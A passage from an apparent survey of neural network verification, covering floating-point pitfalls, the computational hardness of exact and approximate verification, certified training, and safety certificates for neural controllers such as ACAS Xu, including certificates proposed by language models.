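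A more thorough approach is to verify the program that runs the network instead of the mathematical function it approximates. Manino and colleagues give the example of SoftSign(x) = x/(1 + |x|), which some networks use in place of ReLU. This function never decreases as x increases. In 32-bit arithmetic, though, its value falls from 0.9375 at 15 to 0.93749994 at about 15.000003, because the input rises by 2.9 millionths but rounding makes the denominator rise by 3.8 millionths. A proof about real numbers that relied on SoftSign never decreasing would not apply to this program.

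One study tested eight existing software verifiers on 912 C programs written for the purpose, ranging from single functions to neural networks with 170,000 parameters. The correct answers were established in advance, in some cases by trying every possible 32-bit input. Each verifier had up to 15 minutes of processor time per program. On average, the verifiers answered correctly for 11 per cent of the programs and wrongly for 3 per cent. CBMC solved the most, 371, but also reported 121 errors that did not exist. PeSCo declared ten unsafe programs safe, which is the more dangerous mistake. ESBMC solved 162 without a wrong answer.

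The software verifiers did best on single layers with two to ten inputs, where their average success rate was 42 per cent. Their average was below 10 per cent on every type of complete network. They solved 3 per cent of the test programs that consisted of small control networks from the 2022 neural network competition.

Translating the older competition's networks into C also provided some evidence about how much rounding matters in practice. Of 208 properties that neural network verifiers had refuted, Manino and colleagues reproduced a violation in the floating-point C program for 206. Checking the properties that the verifiers had proved is harder, because confirming one in floating-point arithmetic requires a new proof about the program.

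## What exact answers and tight bounds cost

Even if we ignore rounding, an exact answer about a neural network can take too long to compute. Linear programming quickly finds the largest output on any one of the network's linear pieces, but there can be too many pieces to check. If interval or linear bounds don't determine whether 50 of the neurons are active or zero, up to 2⁵⁰ combinations remain, or about 10¹⁵.

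A small network can have this many pieces. If we chain 50 copies of the tent network T, feeding each copy's output into the next, we get a network with 100 neurons whose graph between 0 and 1 rises and falls in 2⁵⁰ straight pieces. Its largest output on this interval is still easy to find. Every copy maps the interval into itself, so the output never exceeds 1. A network with many pieces therefore isn't necessarily hard to verify.

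Having few inputs limits the number of pieces. *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (Soltanalian, 2026) computes maxima for networks with three inputs and one hidden layer of 32 neurons. Each neuron switches along a plane, so the maximum lies at a point where three planes meet, drawn from the 32 switching planes and the six faces of the input box. There are 8,436 ways to choose three of these 38, compared with 4.3 billion combinations of neuron states. With d inputs and k hidden layers of n neurons, this kind of enumeration takes roughly n^(kd) steps. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo and colleagues, 2025) proves that essentially no method does better in general, assuming that the logic problem 3-SAT takes exponential time. Enumeration is therefore practical for three inputs, but an image has far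 too many.

### Logic puzzles as networks

A 3-SAT puzzle is a list of clauses, each requiring at least one of three statements to be true. Bollig (2026), in *Verification of Neural Networks*, uses this example with four unknowns:

- X₁ or X₂ or X₃
- not X₁, or X₂, or not X₃
- not X₂, or X₃, or X₄

The question is whether the variables can be set to true or false so that every clause is satisfied. Setting X₂ and X₃ to true works here, but every known method can take exponential time on large puzzles. 3-SAT is NP-complete, so a fast method for it would give a fast method for every problem whose yes-answers are quick to check.

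We can turn the puzzle into a network whose input xᵢ is 1 if Xᵢ is true and 0 if it is false. For the first clause, the expression 1 − ReLU(1 − x₁ − x₂ − x₃) is 0 when all three inputs are 0, and 1 when at least one of them is 1. For a negated statement, we replace xᵢ with 1 − xᵢ. The network outputs the sum of these expressions over all three clauses, which is the number of satisfied clauses, so the output is 3 exactly when the inputs solve the puzzle.

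Fractional inputs break this encoding because a verifier has to consider the whole box. If every input is ½, each clause expression equals 1 − ReLU(−½) = 1, so even an impossible puzzle appears to have a solution. Bollig therefore adds the output ReLU(x − ½) + ReLU(½ − x) − ½ for each input x, which is zero only at x = 0 and x = 1. The verifier then checks whether the network can reach the full count while all these extra outputs are zero. The network is not much larger than the puzzle, so a fast method for verifying every ReLU network would also solve 3-SAT quickly.

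Wurm (2026), in *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems*, instead designs the neurons so that rounding the inputs to 0 or 1 never lowers the output. The network's maximum therefore equals the largest number of clauses that any assignment can satisfy.

Finding a violation is also no harder than 3-SAT, because a violation is quick to check. Given a list of which neurons are active, a linear program either finds a bad input with that pattern or shows that none exists. Finding a violation is therefore NP-complete.

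### Why a proof of safety can be long

Proving safety requires the opposite answer, that no input in the box is bad. This question is coNP-complete, meaning it is as hard as any problem whose no-answers are quick to check. If every safe network had a short, quickly checkable proof of safety, NP and coNP would be the same class, and most complexity theorists believe they are not. Some safe networks therefore probably have no short proof in any format, and for those, even unlimited computing power for the search would not produce one. The pendulum's energy certificate, by contrast, was hard to find but took one line to check.

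*Hyperlyve* (2026) uses a network as a candidate Lyapunov function V. Proving that V is positive everywhere in a box except at the equilibrium is coNP-complete. The proof is simple once the corners of all the linear pieces are known, because a linear function that is positive at a piece's corners is positive throughout the piece. But there may be exponentially many corners, and finding them takes most of the computation.

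Detecting backdoors is harder still. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that a small pattern in the input, called a trigger, switches on. Detecting one means deciding whether some trigger works on every input in a given set. Wurm proves that when the trigger consists of symbols from a fixed list, this problem is one level above robustness in the polynomial hierarchy, a standard ranking of problems by difficulty. Unless that hierarchy collapses, a polynomial number of robustness checks would not be enough to solve the problem, even if each check were instant.

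Uncertainty about the weights also makes verification harder. A network without ReLUs is linear, and Bollig notes that linear programming verifies it in polynomial time. But if a hardware fault could change the weights, the unknown weights in one layer multiply the unknown results of the previous layer. Wurm proves that verification is then as hard as deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a solution in real numbers, even if each weight can vary only slightly.

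### Narrow and repeated networks

The network for a 3-SAT puzzle is wide, with neurons for every clause and every unknown, but narrow, deep networks can also be hard to verify. With one neuron per layer, the output can only rise or only fall as the input increases, and verification takes polynomial time. *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks* (Bournez, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) proves that verification is NP-complete with four neurons per layer, even if the only input is a number between 0 and 1. The question is open for two or three neurons per layer.

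Their construction stores a list of true and false values as the digits of that number, using base 4 with only the digits 1 and 3. Numbers that start with 1 lie between ¼ and ½, and those that start with 3 lie between ¾ and 1, so the network's output can change gradually between the two ranges. Binary would not work because the first digit jumps from 0 to 1 at ½, and a ReLU network's output cannot jump. Most numbers between 0 and 1 contain a 0 or a 2 in base 4, so part of the network computes an error that is zero only near numbers that use just 1 and 3.

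*Iterated Narrow Networks*, the November 2026 paper by Bournez and colleagues, uses the same kind of digits for its simulated computer programs. Moving to the next digit multiplies a stored number by 4, and a fourth number permanently records whether the network has read an invalid digit. Deciding whether a trajectory reaches an unsafe region is NP-complete if the time limit is written as tally marks, because checking a proposed trajectory then takes at most one step per mark. The problem is NEXP-complete if the limit is written in digits, because a short question can then require an exponentially long simulation. It is undecidable if there is no limit.

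The problem is undecidable even for a single known starting state. If the trajectory reaches the unsafe region, simulation will eventually confirm it. No procedure can do the same for every safe loop, so no checkable certificate format can cover them all. If one did, we could decide the problem by simulating the loop while trying every possible certificate in turn, since one of the two searches would eventually succeed. Any fixed method of proof will therefore fail to prove some true statements about these loops, as with the stability of polynomial differential equations.

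### Approximate answers and random noise

Finding a network's worst output to within 5 per cent is also NP-hard. Soltanalian builds a network whose maximum output is one third of the largest number of a puzzle's clauses that can hold at once. A theorem by Johan Håstad implies that it is NP-hard to distinguish puzzles whose clauses can all hold together from those in which at most 90 per cent can. A method that always found the network's maximum to within 5 per cent would distinguish them.

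Bournez and colleagues prove a similar result for repeated networks with outputs between 0 and 1. Estimating the lowest output over all starting states and times to within any fixed error below ¼ is NP-hard, NEXP-hard or undecidable, again depending on the time limit.

In July 2026, Soltanalian showed that exact verification can stay hard even when a little random noise destroys any exact coincidences among a network's weights. The theorem covers networks with one hidden layer and weights between −1 and 1, with independent noise of standard deviation 2⁻¹¹, or about 0.0005, in every weight and bias. Unless randomised algorithms can solve all NP problems quickly, no sound and complete verifier has polynomial average running time on the noisy versions of every such network. By contrast, noise does help the simplex method for linear programs, which can take exponential time on specially constructed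 problems but takes polynomial time on average once each number has been slightly perturbed at random.

In the proof, the network's maximum is at least m/60, or about 0.017m, away from the safety limit, where m is the number of clauses. The noise shifts the output by at most about 0.009m on average, and larger shifts become exponentially unlikely as m grows. Noise therefore almost never changes whether the network is safe, so a fast verifier for noisy networks would still solve the puzzles.

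### Smooth activation functions

Many networks use smooth functions instead of ReLU, such as the sigmoid σ(x) = eˣ/(eˣ + 1), which rises from 0 to 1. For these networks, it is not even known whether an algorithm can always give the exact answer. The network y = σ(x) + σ(−x) shows where the difficulty lies. Suppose we want to prove that y ≤ 1 for every x between −1 and 1. Writing p and q for the outputs of the two neurons, a violation would be a solution of

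p(eˣ + 1) = eˣ, q(e⁻ˣ + 1) = e⁻ˣ, p + q > 1.

There is no solution, because p + q is always exactly 1. Numerical bounds alone may never prove this, because computing more digits narrows the enclosure to something like 1 ± 10⁻²⁰ or 1 ± 10⁻⁴⁰, which still includes values above 1. Algebra proves it here, since q equals 1/(eˣ + 1). A general algorithm would have to detect every exact equality of this kind.

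Alfred Tarski found an algorithm that decides whether statements about real numbers are true, provided they use only addition, multiplication and comparison. Whether one exists for statements that also include the exponential function has been an open question since the 1950s. *DNN Verification, Reachability, and the Exponential Function Problem* (Isac, Zohar and colleagues, 2023) proves that it exists if and only if there is an algorithm for verifying networks built from ReLU, sigmoid, tanh and ln(ReLU(x) + 1). The proof needs the last function, which is uncommon in practice. For networks that use only the other three, the paper shows that an algorithm for statements with the exponential function would be sufficient for verification, but not that it is necessary.

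*Verisig* (2018) shows that verifying sigmoid networks is decidable if Schanuel's conjecture, an unproved statement about exponentials, is true. It also proves decidability for networks with one hidden layer under mild assumptions. In November 2026, Bournez and colleagues still described the general question as depending on contested hypotheses.

The usual remedy is to allow a tolerance δ. The verifier must report a violation if some output comes within δ of the forbidden region, and must report safety if every output stays more than 2δ away. In between, either answer is acceptable. This makes the problem decidable, because the verifier no longer has to detect exact coincidences, but it is still NP-complete, even with six neurons per layer. Bournez and colleagues prove this for tanh, sigmoid, GELU and other common functions by approximating a hard-to-verify ReLU network with a smooth one,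 closely enough that the answer stays the same. Their theorem does not cover softmax or attention, so it does not directly apply to transformers.

### The convex relaxation barrier

A verifier that gives up exactness can compute bounds quickly, but some looseness is unavoidable. The clipping network C(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − ½) has a maximum of ½ for x between −1 and 1, but the best linear bound in the previous section was ¾. The tightest convex region containing the graph of a single ReLU is a triangle. At x = ½, the two triangles allow the first neuron to output ¾ and the second to output 0, so they allow C = ¾. Any method that encloses each neuron separately in a convex region must therefore give a bound of at least ¾, however much computation it uses.

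Salman and colleagues named this limit the convex relaxation barrier in 2019. These errors can accumulate. If we sum 20 copies of C with separate inputs, the true maximum is 10, but the bound is 15. To get a tighter bound, a verifier has to analyze several neurons together or split the problem into cases, and the number of cases can grow exponentially.

### Training networks to have tight bounds

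Since a network's weights affect how loose its bounds are, researchers can train it to be easier to verify. Vorobyov and Ilyushin use a layer with outputs x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂ to show how interval arithmetic overestimates ranges. Two such layers in a row double both inputs, but interval arithmetic makes the ranges four times as wide because it ignores the cancellation. After ten layers, the true ranges are 32 times as wide as the input ranges, and the computed ones are 1,024 times as wide. Weights that rely less on cancellation give tighter bounds.

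Ordinary training adjusts the weights to reduce the error on each training image. Certified training based on interval bound propagation (IBP) puts a box around each image, computes interval bounds on the network's outputs over that box, and reduces the largest error those bounds allow. This discourages weights that give loose bounds even when the network's outputs are safe, which restricts what the network can learn. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (2026) compares IBP with three refinements, CROWN-IBP, SABR and MTL-IBP. MTL-IBP combines the largest error allowed by the interval bounds with the error on altered images found by an attack.

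Training a network for robustness can greatly reduce its accuracy. *VanillaBench* (2026) measures the accuracy of image classifiers trained to resist attacks, without requiring proof that they do. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour images in ten classes, its ordinary reference model labels 99.44 per cent of images correctly. Models trained to withstand changes of up to 8/255 in each pixel label between 82 and 94 per cent of unaltered images correctly, and between 27 and 64 per cent under a standard set of attacks. The 2026 competition's network trained for provable robustness to changes of the same size labelled 57.7 per cent of unaltered images correctly.

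These networks differ in size and training, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of provability on accuracy, and other certifiable networks may do better. It does suggest that making a network resist attacks reduces its accuracy on ordinary images, and that making this resistance provable reduces it further. The loss is smaller when the proof has to cover smaller changes, as with the competition's more accurate network, which was trained for changes of up to 2/255.

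Robust models are also less accurate on larger images, even when their robustness is not proven. For ImageNet models robust to changes of up to 4/255, *VanillaBench* reports accuracies of 50 to 84 per cent on unaltered images, compared with 93.58 per cent for the ordinary reference model.

### Choosing networks that are easy to verify

The hard cases in the hardness theorems are networks with logic puzzles or computer programs built into their weights, so the theorems don't show that useful networks are hard to verify. Bournez and colleagues acknowledge that their worst-case analysis does not explain how verifiers perform on trained networks, and the tools in the competition settled most instances. Designers can also choose a network structure that makes verification easy.

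One such structure is monotonicity, where raising an input never lowers the output. The largest output over a box is then at its upper corner, and one forward pass finds it. Deciding whether an arbitrary ReLU network is monotone is coNP-complete, as Wurm notes, so the designer has to build the property in. A ReLU network with no negative weights is always monotone, and interval arithmetic gives exact bounds for it. Monotonicity suits a model of how risk rises with speed, but not an image classifier, since brightening a pixel can make a label either more or less likely.

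Additive models compute a separate score for each input and add the scores. The lowest total is the sum of the lowest individual scores, so verification splits into problems with one input each. *Additive Models Explained* (Bassan, Moshkovitz and Katz, 2025) studies how hard it is to check that fixing some inputs guarantees a model's prediction, whatever the others are. This check takes polynomial time if the scores are splines (curves made of polynomial pieces), but it is coNP-hard if each score comes from a neural network with a continuous input. The hardness is consistent with the result that even a network with one input can be hard to verify. When every input has only a few possible values, the check takes polynomial time for both kinds of model, because a computer can try each input's values separately. But additive models cannot represent interactions between inputs, such as a drug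 that is dangerous only in combination with another.

For repeated networks, Bournez and colleagues suggest requiring that the network never move two states farther apart. Their hard examples multiply small differences by 4 at each shift, which such a network could not do. They believe this requirement would make the problem easier than NEXP-complete when there is a time limit, and decidable when there is none, but they have not proved it. Soltanalian does not rule out fast verification when few neurons are undecided or when training leaves a wide margin of safety.

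Design helps less when the user doesn't control how the supplier built the network. A malicious supplier could choose a hard case. Wurm cites a result by Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, a supplier can plant a backdoor that no efficient test can detect. A user could still refuse any network that comes without a proof of safety, and the supplier would then have to find the proof. Whether powerful general-purpose systems could meet that demand is disputed, and the accuracy figures for image classifiers give some reason for doubt.

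### Four ways of paying

Verification can be slow, give a loose bound, answer a narrower question or require a restricted network, and users can often exchange one of these drawbacks for another. Suppose 50 neurons are undecided in the box around an image. Checking every combination of their states at a million per second could take 36 years. A convex relaxation might take less than a second, but its bound may be too loose to prove the property. If a smaller box leaves only 20 neurons undecided, checking the roughly one million combinations takes about a second, but the proof then covers smaller changes to the image. Retraining the network so that only 20 neurons are undecided in the original box would preserve the original question, but would probably make the network less accurate.

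## Stability and safety proofs for systems steered by neural networks

A network that steers a car, an aircraft or a power grid forms a closed loop with the plant, the physical system it controls. If a differential equation describes the plant, Lyapunov functions and barrier certificates apply to the loop almost unchanged, because the network's output, called the control, is only one term on the equation's right-hand side.

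Bounds on a neural network's output are not enough to prove that the system it steers is safe. Suppose a verifier has proved that a car's network commands full braking, 5 m/s², whenever an obstacle is within 50 metres. From 20 m/s, the car stops in 40 metres. From 30 m/s, it needs 90 metres, so if it starts braking 50 metres away, it hits the obstacle at 20 m/s even though the proved property holds.

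A proof of safety also has to use the car's motion. Let d be the distance to the obstacle and v the speed. While the car brakes, v²/10 and d both fall at the rate v, so B = v²/10 − d stays constant. In a collision, d = 0 and v is positive, so B is positive. A car that starts braking 50 metres from the obstacle at 22 m/s has B = −1.6, so it stops in time.

### Aircraft collision avoidance

ACAS Xu is a system that advises unmanned aircraft how to turn to avoid another aircraft. Its designers precomputed the best advice for each situation and stored it in a table. According to *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (2020), the table takes up more than 2 gigabytes, which is too much for older aircraft computers, while a proposed replacement of 45 neural networks takes up about 3 megabytes. The previous advice and the time until the two aircraft reach the same altitude determine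 which network runs. That network receives the distance between the aircraft, two angles and both speeds, and outputs one of five advisories: a weak or strong turn to either side, or no turn.

These networks became a standard test for verifiers. Reluplex, one of the first verifiers, proved ten properties of them. A typical property is that the network commands a turn if the intruder is straight ahead and approaching. Proving this doesn't guarantee that the turn comes early enough, or that the command a second later won't reverse it. *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2019) argued that a safety proof therefore has to include the aircraft's motion.

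Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, analysed the whole control loop under assumptions that favour the system. The sensors are perfect, the aircraft follows each advisory instantly, and the intruder flies straight at constant speed. A state is unsafe if the aircraft are at the same altitude and less than 500 feet apart horizontally.

The method works backwards from the unsafe states. For each small group of these states and each possible advisory, a program calculates exactly where the aircraft could have been one second earlier. It then runs the networks on those earlier states to check whether the networks would have given that advisory. If not, that path is impossible. The program continues backwards until either no possible paths remain or it reaches a state with the aircraft more than 60,760 feet apart, where an encounter begins.

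There are infinitely many earlier states, so Bak and Tran analyse a modified system that rounds positions, headings and speeds before they reach the network. They then only need to run the network on a finite list of inputs, which works for any architecture. They prove that finer and finer rounding eventually yields either a safety proof for the rounded system or a real collision in the original one. For ACAS Xu, they found real collisions. With tighter limits on the aircraft's own speed, they proved the rounded system safe, at least at the one-second intervals they checked.

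Another way to certify the networks is to compare them with the table they replace. Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026), in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, do this for simplified open-source versions of the system. They run the network at every point of the table's grid and store the correct advice wherever the network gets it wrong. Their networks reproduce at least 97 per cent of the entries, so the list of corrections is short. For horizontal manoeuvres, the network and list together are almost a thousand times smaller than the table.

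The combined system provably agrees with the table at every grid point. This guarantee does not cover the states between grid points or prove that aircraft following the table stay apart. The full ACAS X tables are also up to 10,000 times larger than the simplified ones.

### Following the loop forward in time

The enclosure methods of the previous sections also apply to a closed loop. A program encloses the network's outputs over a box of states, encloses the states the plant can reach under those controls, and repeats from the new box. If the program treats the control as independent of the state, the boxes grow too quickly, for the same reason that interval arithmetic overestimates the range of x − 0.1x.

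Current test problems are small. *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) uses a cart, a car and a rotating aircraft, each with at most six state variables. One problem in *Closing the Loop* (2026) is to show that a system with four variables, starting anywhere in a box with sides of 0.1, stays within a given box for 20 one-second steps. Its controller has three hidden layers of 100 neurons. Another controller has 500 neurons and runs for 50 steps from a box with sides between 0.01 and 0.05.

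A proof of this kind covers only the chosen number of steps, unless the final box lies inside an earlier one. Certificates are not limited to a fixed number of steps.

### From a bound on the network to safety for all time

Zhao, Zeng and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Safe Neural Network Controllers with Barrier Certificates*, use the example of a car that drives at speed 1 and has to follow a straight line. Let d be its distance to one side of the line and θ the angle between its heading and the line. Then

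d′ = sin θ, θ′ = −u,

where u is the turning rate that the network outputs. The car starts with d between −1 and 1 and θ between −π/16 and π/16. It is unsafe if it drifts more than 5 from the line or turns more than a right angle away from it.

For the steering rule u = 0.1d + θ, we can write down a certificate by hand. Let

W = 1 − cos θ + 0.05d² + 0.1d sin θ.

W is below 0.09 at every starting state and at least 0.95 when the car reaches the edge of the unsafe set. On the surface W = 0.5, W decreases at a rate of at least 0.07. Therefore B = W − 0.5 is a strict barrier certificate, whose rate of change needs to be checked only on the surface B = 0.

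A trained network will only approximate 0.1d + θ. If its output is off by e, the rate of change of W is off by at most |e| times |sin θ + 0.1d cos θ|. Comparing this bound with the rate of change for the exact output shows that W still decreases everywhere on the surface if |e| is at most 0.3. So the car stays safe forever with any network whose output is within 0.3 of 0.1d + θ for all d between −5 and 5 and all θ between −π/2 and π/2.

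That last condition concerns a single evaluation of the network over a box with two inputs, and verifiers can answer this type of question. Bounds on a network help establish closed-loop safety when a certificate determines which bounds to prove.

### Learning a certificate and checking it

Finding W by hand required a simple steering rule and some trial and error. Zhao and colleagues instead train two networks together, a controller with five hidden neurons and a barrier function with ten. They sample points from the region and penalise the networks wherever a certificate condition fails. Once the penalty reaches zero, the conditions hold at all the sampled points but may fail between them.

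A separate program therefore has to check the conditions over the whole region. This is usually an SMT solver, which takes a logical formula about numbers and either finds values that satisfy it or proves that none exist. Here the formula describes a state that violates a condition. If the solver proves that no such state exists, the candidate is a certificate. If it finds one, the learner adds that state to its training data and trains a new candidate. *Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems* (Abate, 2025) describes this loop, called counterexample-guided inductive synthesis, and remarks that it works surprisingly often given that it pairs an imprecise learner with a formal verifier.

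Neural network verifiers can also check Lyapunov and barrier conditions. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026) explains how to do this with α,β-CROWN. *Synthesis and SOS-based Stability Verification of a Neural-Network-Based Controller* (2025) uses sums of squares to verify the stability of a controller that balances a two-wheeled robot. This works because polynomials can describe a ReLU exactly: y = ReLU(z) is equivalent to y ≥ 0, y ≥ z and y(y − z) = 0. The method may be able to handle networks with hundreds of neurons.

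The stable system x′ = −x + y, y′ = −x − y³ shows how counterexamples guide the search. Suppose the learner tries V = x² + by² for different values of b. The rate of change is

V̇ = −2x² + 2(1 − b)xy − 2by⁴.

- With b = 2, the checker finds that V̇ is positive at (−0.05, 0.1). Making it negative there requires b below 1.53.
- With b = 0.5, V̇ is positive at (0.02, 0.1). Making it negative there requires b above 0.76.
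- With b = 1.15, roughly halfway between those limits, V̇ is positive only at some points within about 0.07 of the equilibrium.

The only value that works everywhere is b = 1. A learner that keeps halving the interval may approach 1 without ever reaching it. Many tools avoid this problem by ignoring a small disc around the equilibrium. With a disc of radius 0.1, they would accept b = 1.15, which proves that trajectories end up close to the equilibrium but not that they converge to it.

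A counterexample in this search refutes only the candidate certificate, so the system may still be stable. When verifying a network's outputs, by contrast, one bad input proves the property false. The search for a certificate can fail because the system is unsafe, but also because the candidate network is too small, the region is too large, training got stuck or the solver ran out of time. The failure alone doesn't reveal the cause. Some failures are unavoidable, since no algorithm can decide safety for every closed loop.

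If the checker is sound, a successful check proves the property for the given equations, even if the learner had bugs or bad training data. Some methods replace the checker with a statistical guarantee based on the training samples. Abate describes this as a way to handle larger systems without a full model, but the guarantee is then probabilistic, and its validity depends on how the samples were drawn.

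### Making the check part of training

*Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems* (Kranzlmüller, Koller and colleagues, 2026) combines training and verification. The method bounds the values of a candidate certificate B over whole sets and uses these bounds to compute the training penalty, rather than penalising violations at sample points. For the unsafe set, the penalty is max(0, ε − l), where l is a proved lower bound on B over the set and ε is a small positive number. When this penalty is zero, B is positive at every unsafe state.

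The condition on Ḃ, the rate of change of B, has to hold on the surface B = 0, which moves as the network trains. At each training step, the program cuts the region into pieces, discards those where its bounds show that B cannot be zero, and bounds Ḃ on the rest. When all the penalties are zero, the proof is complete without a separate check, provided the code that computes the bounds is correct.

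The method was tested on 13 systems with two to nine variables, ten times each from different random starting weights, and produced a certificate every time. The table gives average times on five of the systems, with success rates below 100 per cent in brackets. FOSSIL uses the learn-and-check loop, and PRoTECT uses sums of squares to search for polynomial certificates.

| System | Variables | Set-based training | FOSSIL | PRoTECT |
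|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 4 | 0.5 s | 9.9 s | 0.8 s |
| Linear | 8 | 1.0 s | 47.7 s (80%) | 67.8 s |
| Polynomial | 3 | 2.1 s | 0.5 s | 16.9 s |
| With exponentials | 2 | 19.0 s | 0.1 s | not supported |
| Non-polynomial | 9 | 1.1 s | 1.6 s | not supported |

The new method was faster than FOSSIL on nine of the 13 systems, and much slower on the one with exponentials. Its perfect success rate also depends on choosing a suitable network for each system. When Kranzlmüller and colleagues tried three network designs with four ways of dividing the region, success rates on three of the systems ranged from 0 to 100 per cent. The networks in these trials were tiny, with at most ten hidden neurons. In all 13 problems, the network is the certificate and the system's equations are given, so the results do not show how well the method would work on a system steered by a large neural controller.

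### Thousands of variables

The largest certified systems have far more than nine variables, but they satisfy strong assumptions. Alavi, Zamani and Jafarpour (2026), in *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity*, consider systems that move in discrete steps and are monotone, meaning that raising any variable now never lowers any variable at the next step. Road traffic can behave this way, since more cars on one stretch never mean fewer on the next. They also assume the unsafe set is upper-closed, meaning that raising a variable never turns an unsafe state into a safe one.

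Under these assumptions, a safe system always has a certificate B that is itself monotone, so a whole box of states can be checked using only its lowest corner l and highest corner h. Let F be the map from one state to the next, and let δ be a threshold. The program checks that if B(l) ≤ δ, then B(F(h)) ≤ δ. Take any state x in the box with B(x) ≤ δ. Since l is below x, B(l) ≤ δ, so the check gives B(F(h)) ≤ δ. Since F(x) is below F(h), B(F(x)) ≤ δ too.

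For example, suppose 10,000 road sections form a ring, and each section's density at the next step is 0.5 times its current density plus 0.4 times that of the section behind it. If every density is between 0 and ½, none can exceed 0.45 at the next step. One simulation from the corner where every density is ½ proves that no section's density ever exceeds ½. The corresponding certificate is the largest density on the ring. Alavi and colleagues build this function, the maximum of all the variables, into the network they train as the certificate.

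The largest example is a model of 13,659 coupled oscillators, with connections taken from a power-grid test case. The method trained a controller and a certificate together in 787 seconds, using 13,666 simulator runs. Training took 542 seconds and 151,001 runs for a traffic network with 1,000 variables, and almost four hours for a 1,000-variable model of protein production. In each benchmark, a state is unsafe if at least one variable exceeds a fixed limit.

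FOSSIL did not solve any of these large problems within 12 hours. It succeeded on a population model with two species and failed with three. But Kranzlmüller and colleagues found that FOSSIL solved a nine-variable problem in 1.6 seconds, so the number of variables alone is a poor guide to difficulty.

The theorem that the number of simulator runs grows only in proportion to the number of variables assumes that the number of boxes doesn't grow as variables are added, which isn't guaranteed. One traffic example with two variables required 103,000 boxes with a look-ahead of only one step. A longer look-ahead reduces the number of boxes, and the certificate for the 1,000-variable traffic network used a look-ahead of 50,000 steps.

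The method also assumes monotonicity without access to the system's equations, and if the assumption is wrong, the certificate may be wrong too. Alavi and colleagues point out that many real systems are not monotone, although one can embed them in larger systems that are. Collision avoidance does not fit the assumption about unsafe sets, at least when positions are the variables, because an aircraft can leave the unsafe set by moving further in either direction.

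Zhou, Wu and Yang (2026), in *Neural Cooperative Reach-While-Avoid Certificates for Interconnected Systems*, rely on repetition instead. In a line of identical automated vehicles, each vehicle gets its own Lyapunov function, and the functions of its neighbours limit how fast it may grow. With two vehicles, the conditions might be

V₁′ ≤ −2V₁ + V₂, V₂′ ≤ V₁ − 2V₂.

Adding the two inequalities gives (V₁ + V₂)′ ≤ −(V₁ + V₂), so both functions shrink to zero. If the coupling terms were 3V₂ and 3V₁, the inequalities would allow both functions to grow. In general, the eigenvalues of the coefficient matrix must satisfy a condition.

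Training controllers and certificates for three vehicles behind a leader, and checking them with the verifier Marabou, took about 2,200 seconds. Starting from scratch took 7,200 seconds for six vehicles and did not finish for 30. Zhou and colleagues reused the three-vehicle controllers and certificates for 30 and 300 vehicles, with no extra training or checking time.

The theorem they give for this step doesn't quite justify it. It requires a one-to-one map from the vehicles of the new system to those of the old one, and 300 vehicles cannot each have a different counterpart among three. A proof for 300 would have to let many vehicles share a counterpart and then establish the eigenvalue condition for the larger table. Such a proof is plausible if each vehicle responds only to those ahead, because the table is then triangular and its eigenvalues are its diagonal entries.

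The proof also depends on how well the model matches the vehicles. Zhou and colleagues train networks to imitate the equations of motion, measure the largest error on a grid of states, and treat this error as a bound everywhere, although the true error could be larger between grid points. In simulations, the certified controller increased the average time to collision from 27.4 to 27.9 and tracked the desired speed slightly less accurately than the original, but the certificate does not guarantee either result.

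### Certificates proposed by language models

A language model can propose candidate certificates, because the checker verifies each one regardless of its source. *LLM2Cert* (Cao, Song and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to propose a certificate and, where necessary, a controller, both written as formulas. The program turns the certificate conditions into separate statements and tests them on sample points. It sends most of those that pass to SMT solvers and the rest to a second agent that tries to prove them in Lean. Counterexamples and failed proofs go back to the language model, which has up to five attempts.

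One of their examples is

x₁′ = x₂ + u₀, x₂′ = −0.3x₁ − 0.2(1 + cos x₁)x₂ − 0.1x₁³ + u₁.

The system starts within 0.6 of the origin and must stay out of a disc of radius 1 around (2, 2). The language model proposed the controls u₀ = −x₁/(1 + x₁²) and u₁ = −x₂/(1 + x₂²). Its certificate, in the sign convention used above, was B = x₁² + x₂² − 1, which is negative in the starting region and positive in the unsafe disc.

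SMT solvers quickly confirmed these signs and the limits on the controls. They could not confirm that B decreases on the circle B = 0, because some don't support cosines, one requires every variable to have finite bounds, and the last ran out of time. The Lean agent proved it on the third attempt. On the circle, x₁² + x₂² = 1, so the two controls reduce B at a combined rate of at least 1. The cosine term never increases B, and the remaining terms can increase it at a rate of at most 0.7, so B falls at a rate of at least 0.3.

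Cao and colleagues assembled a benchmark of 105 stability and safety problems, 25 of them with five or more variables. LLM2Cert solved 81. It would have solved 63 with a single proposal and no feedback. The full run took two and a half hours.

SMT solvers were better at verifying certificates for polynomial systems, and Lean was better on the other systems. Of the 81 certificates that LLM2Cert found, the solvers alone verified 59 and Lean alone verified 64. The solvers verified all 41 of the polynomial systems in less than two seconds on average, while Lean verified 30 of these and took more than eight minutes for each. On the other 40 systems, Lean verified 34 and the solvers 18. The Lean agent also did much better with good error messages. Of 26 statements whose first proof had failed, it eventually proved 21 when it received an organised description of each error, but only one when it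 was told only that the proof had failed.

Five older tools together supported 51 of the problems and solved 19 by their own standards. Only 11 of those solutions met the exact conditions that Cao and colleagues required, which allow no numerical tolerance or excluded region around the equilibrium. LLM2Cert solved 40 of the 51 but did not solve two that the older tools had solved.

Most of LLM2Cert's proofs still depend on SMT solvers. Solvers verified 253 of the 296 statements behind the 81 certificates, and LLM2Cert accepts their results without a proof that Lean can check. The controllers are also short formulas, which are much easier to reason about than neural networks with thousands of weights, so these results don't show that language models can find certificates for systems steered by large networks.

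### Barrier functions inside language models

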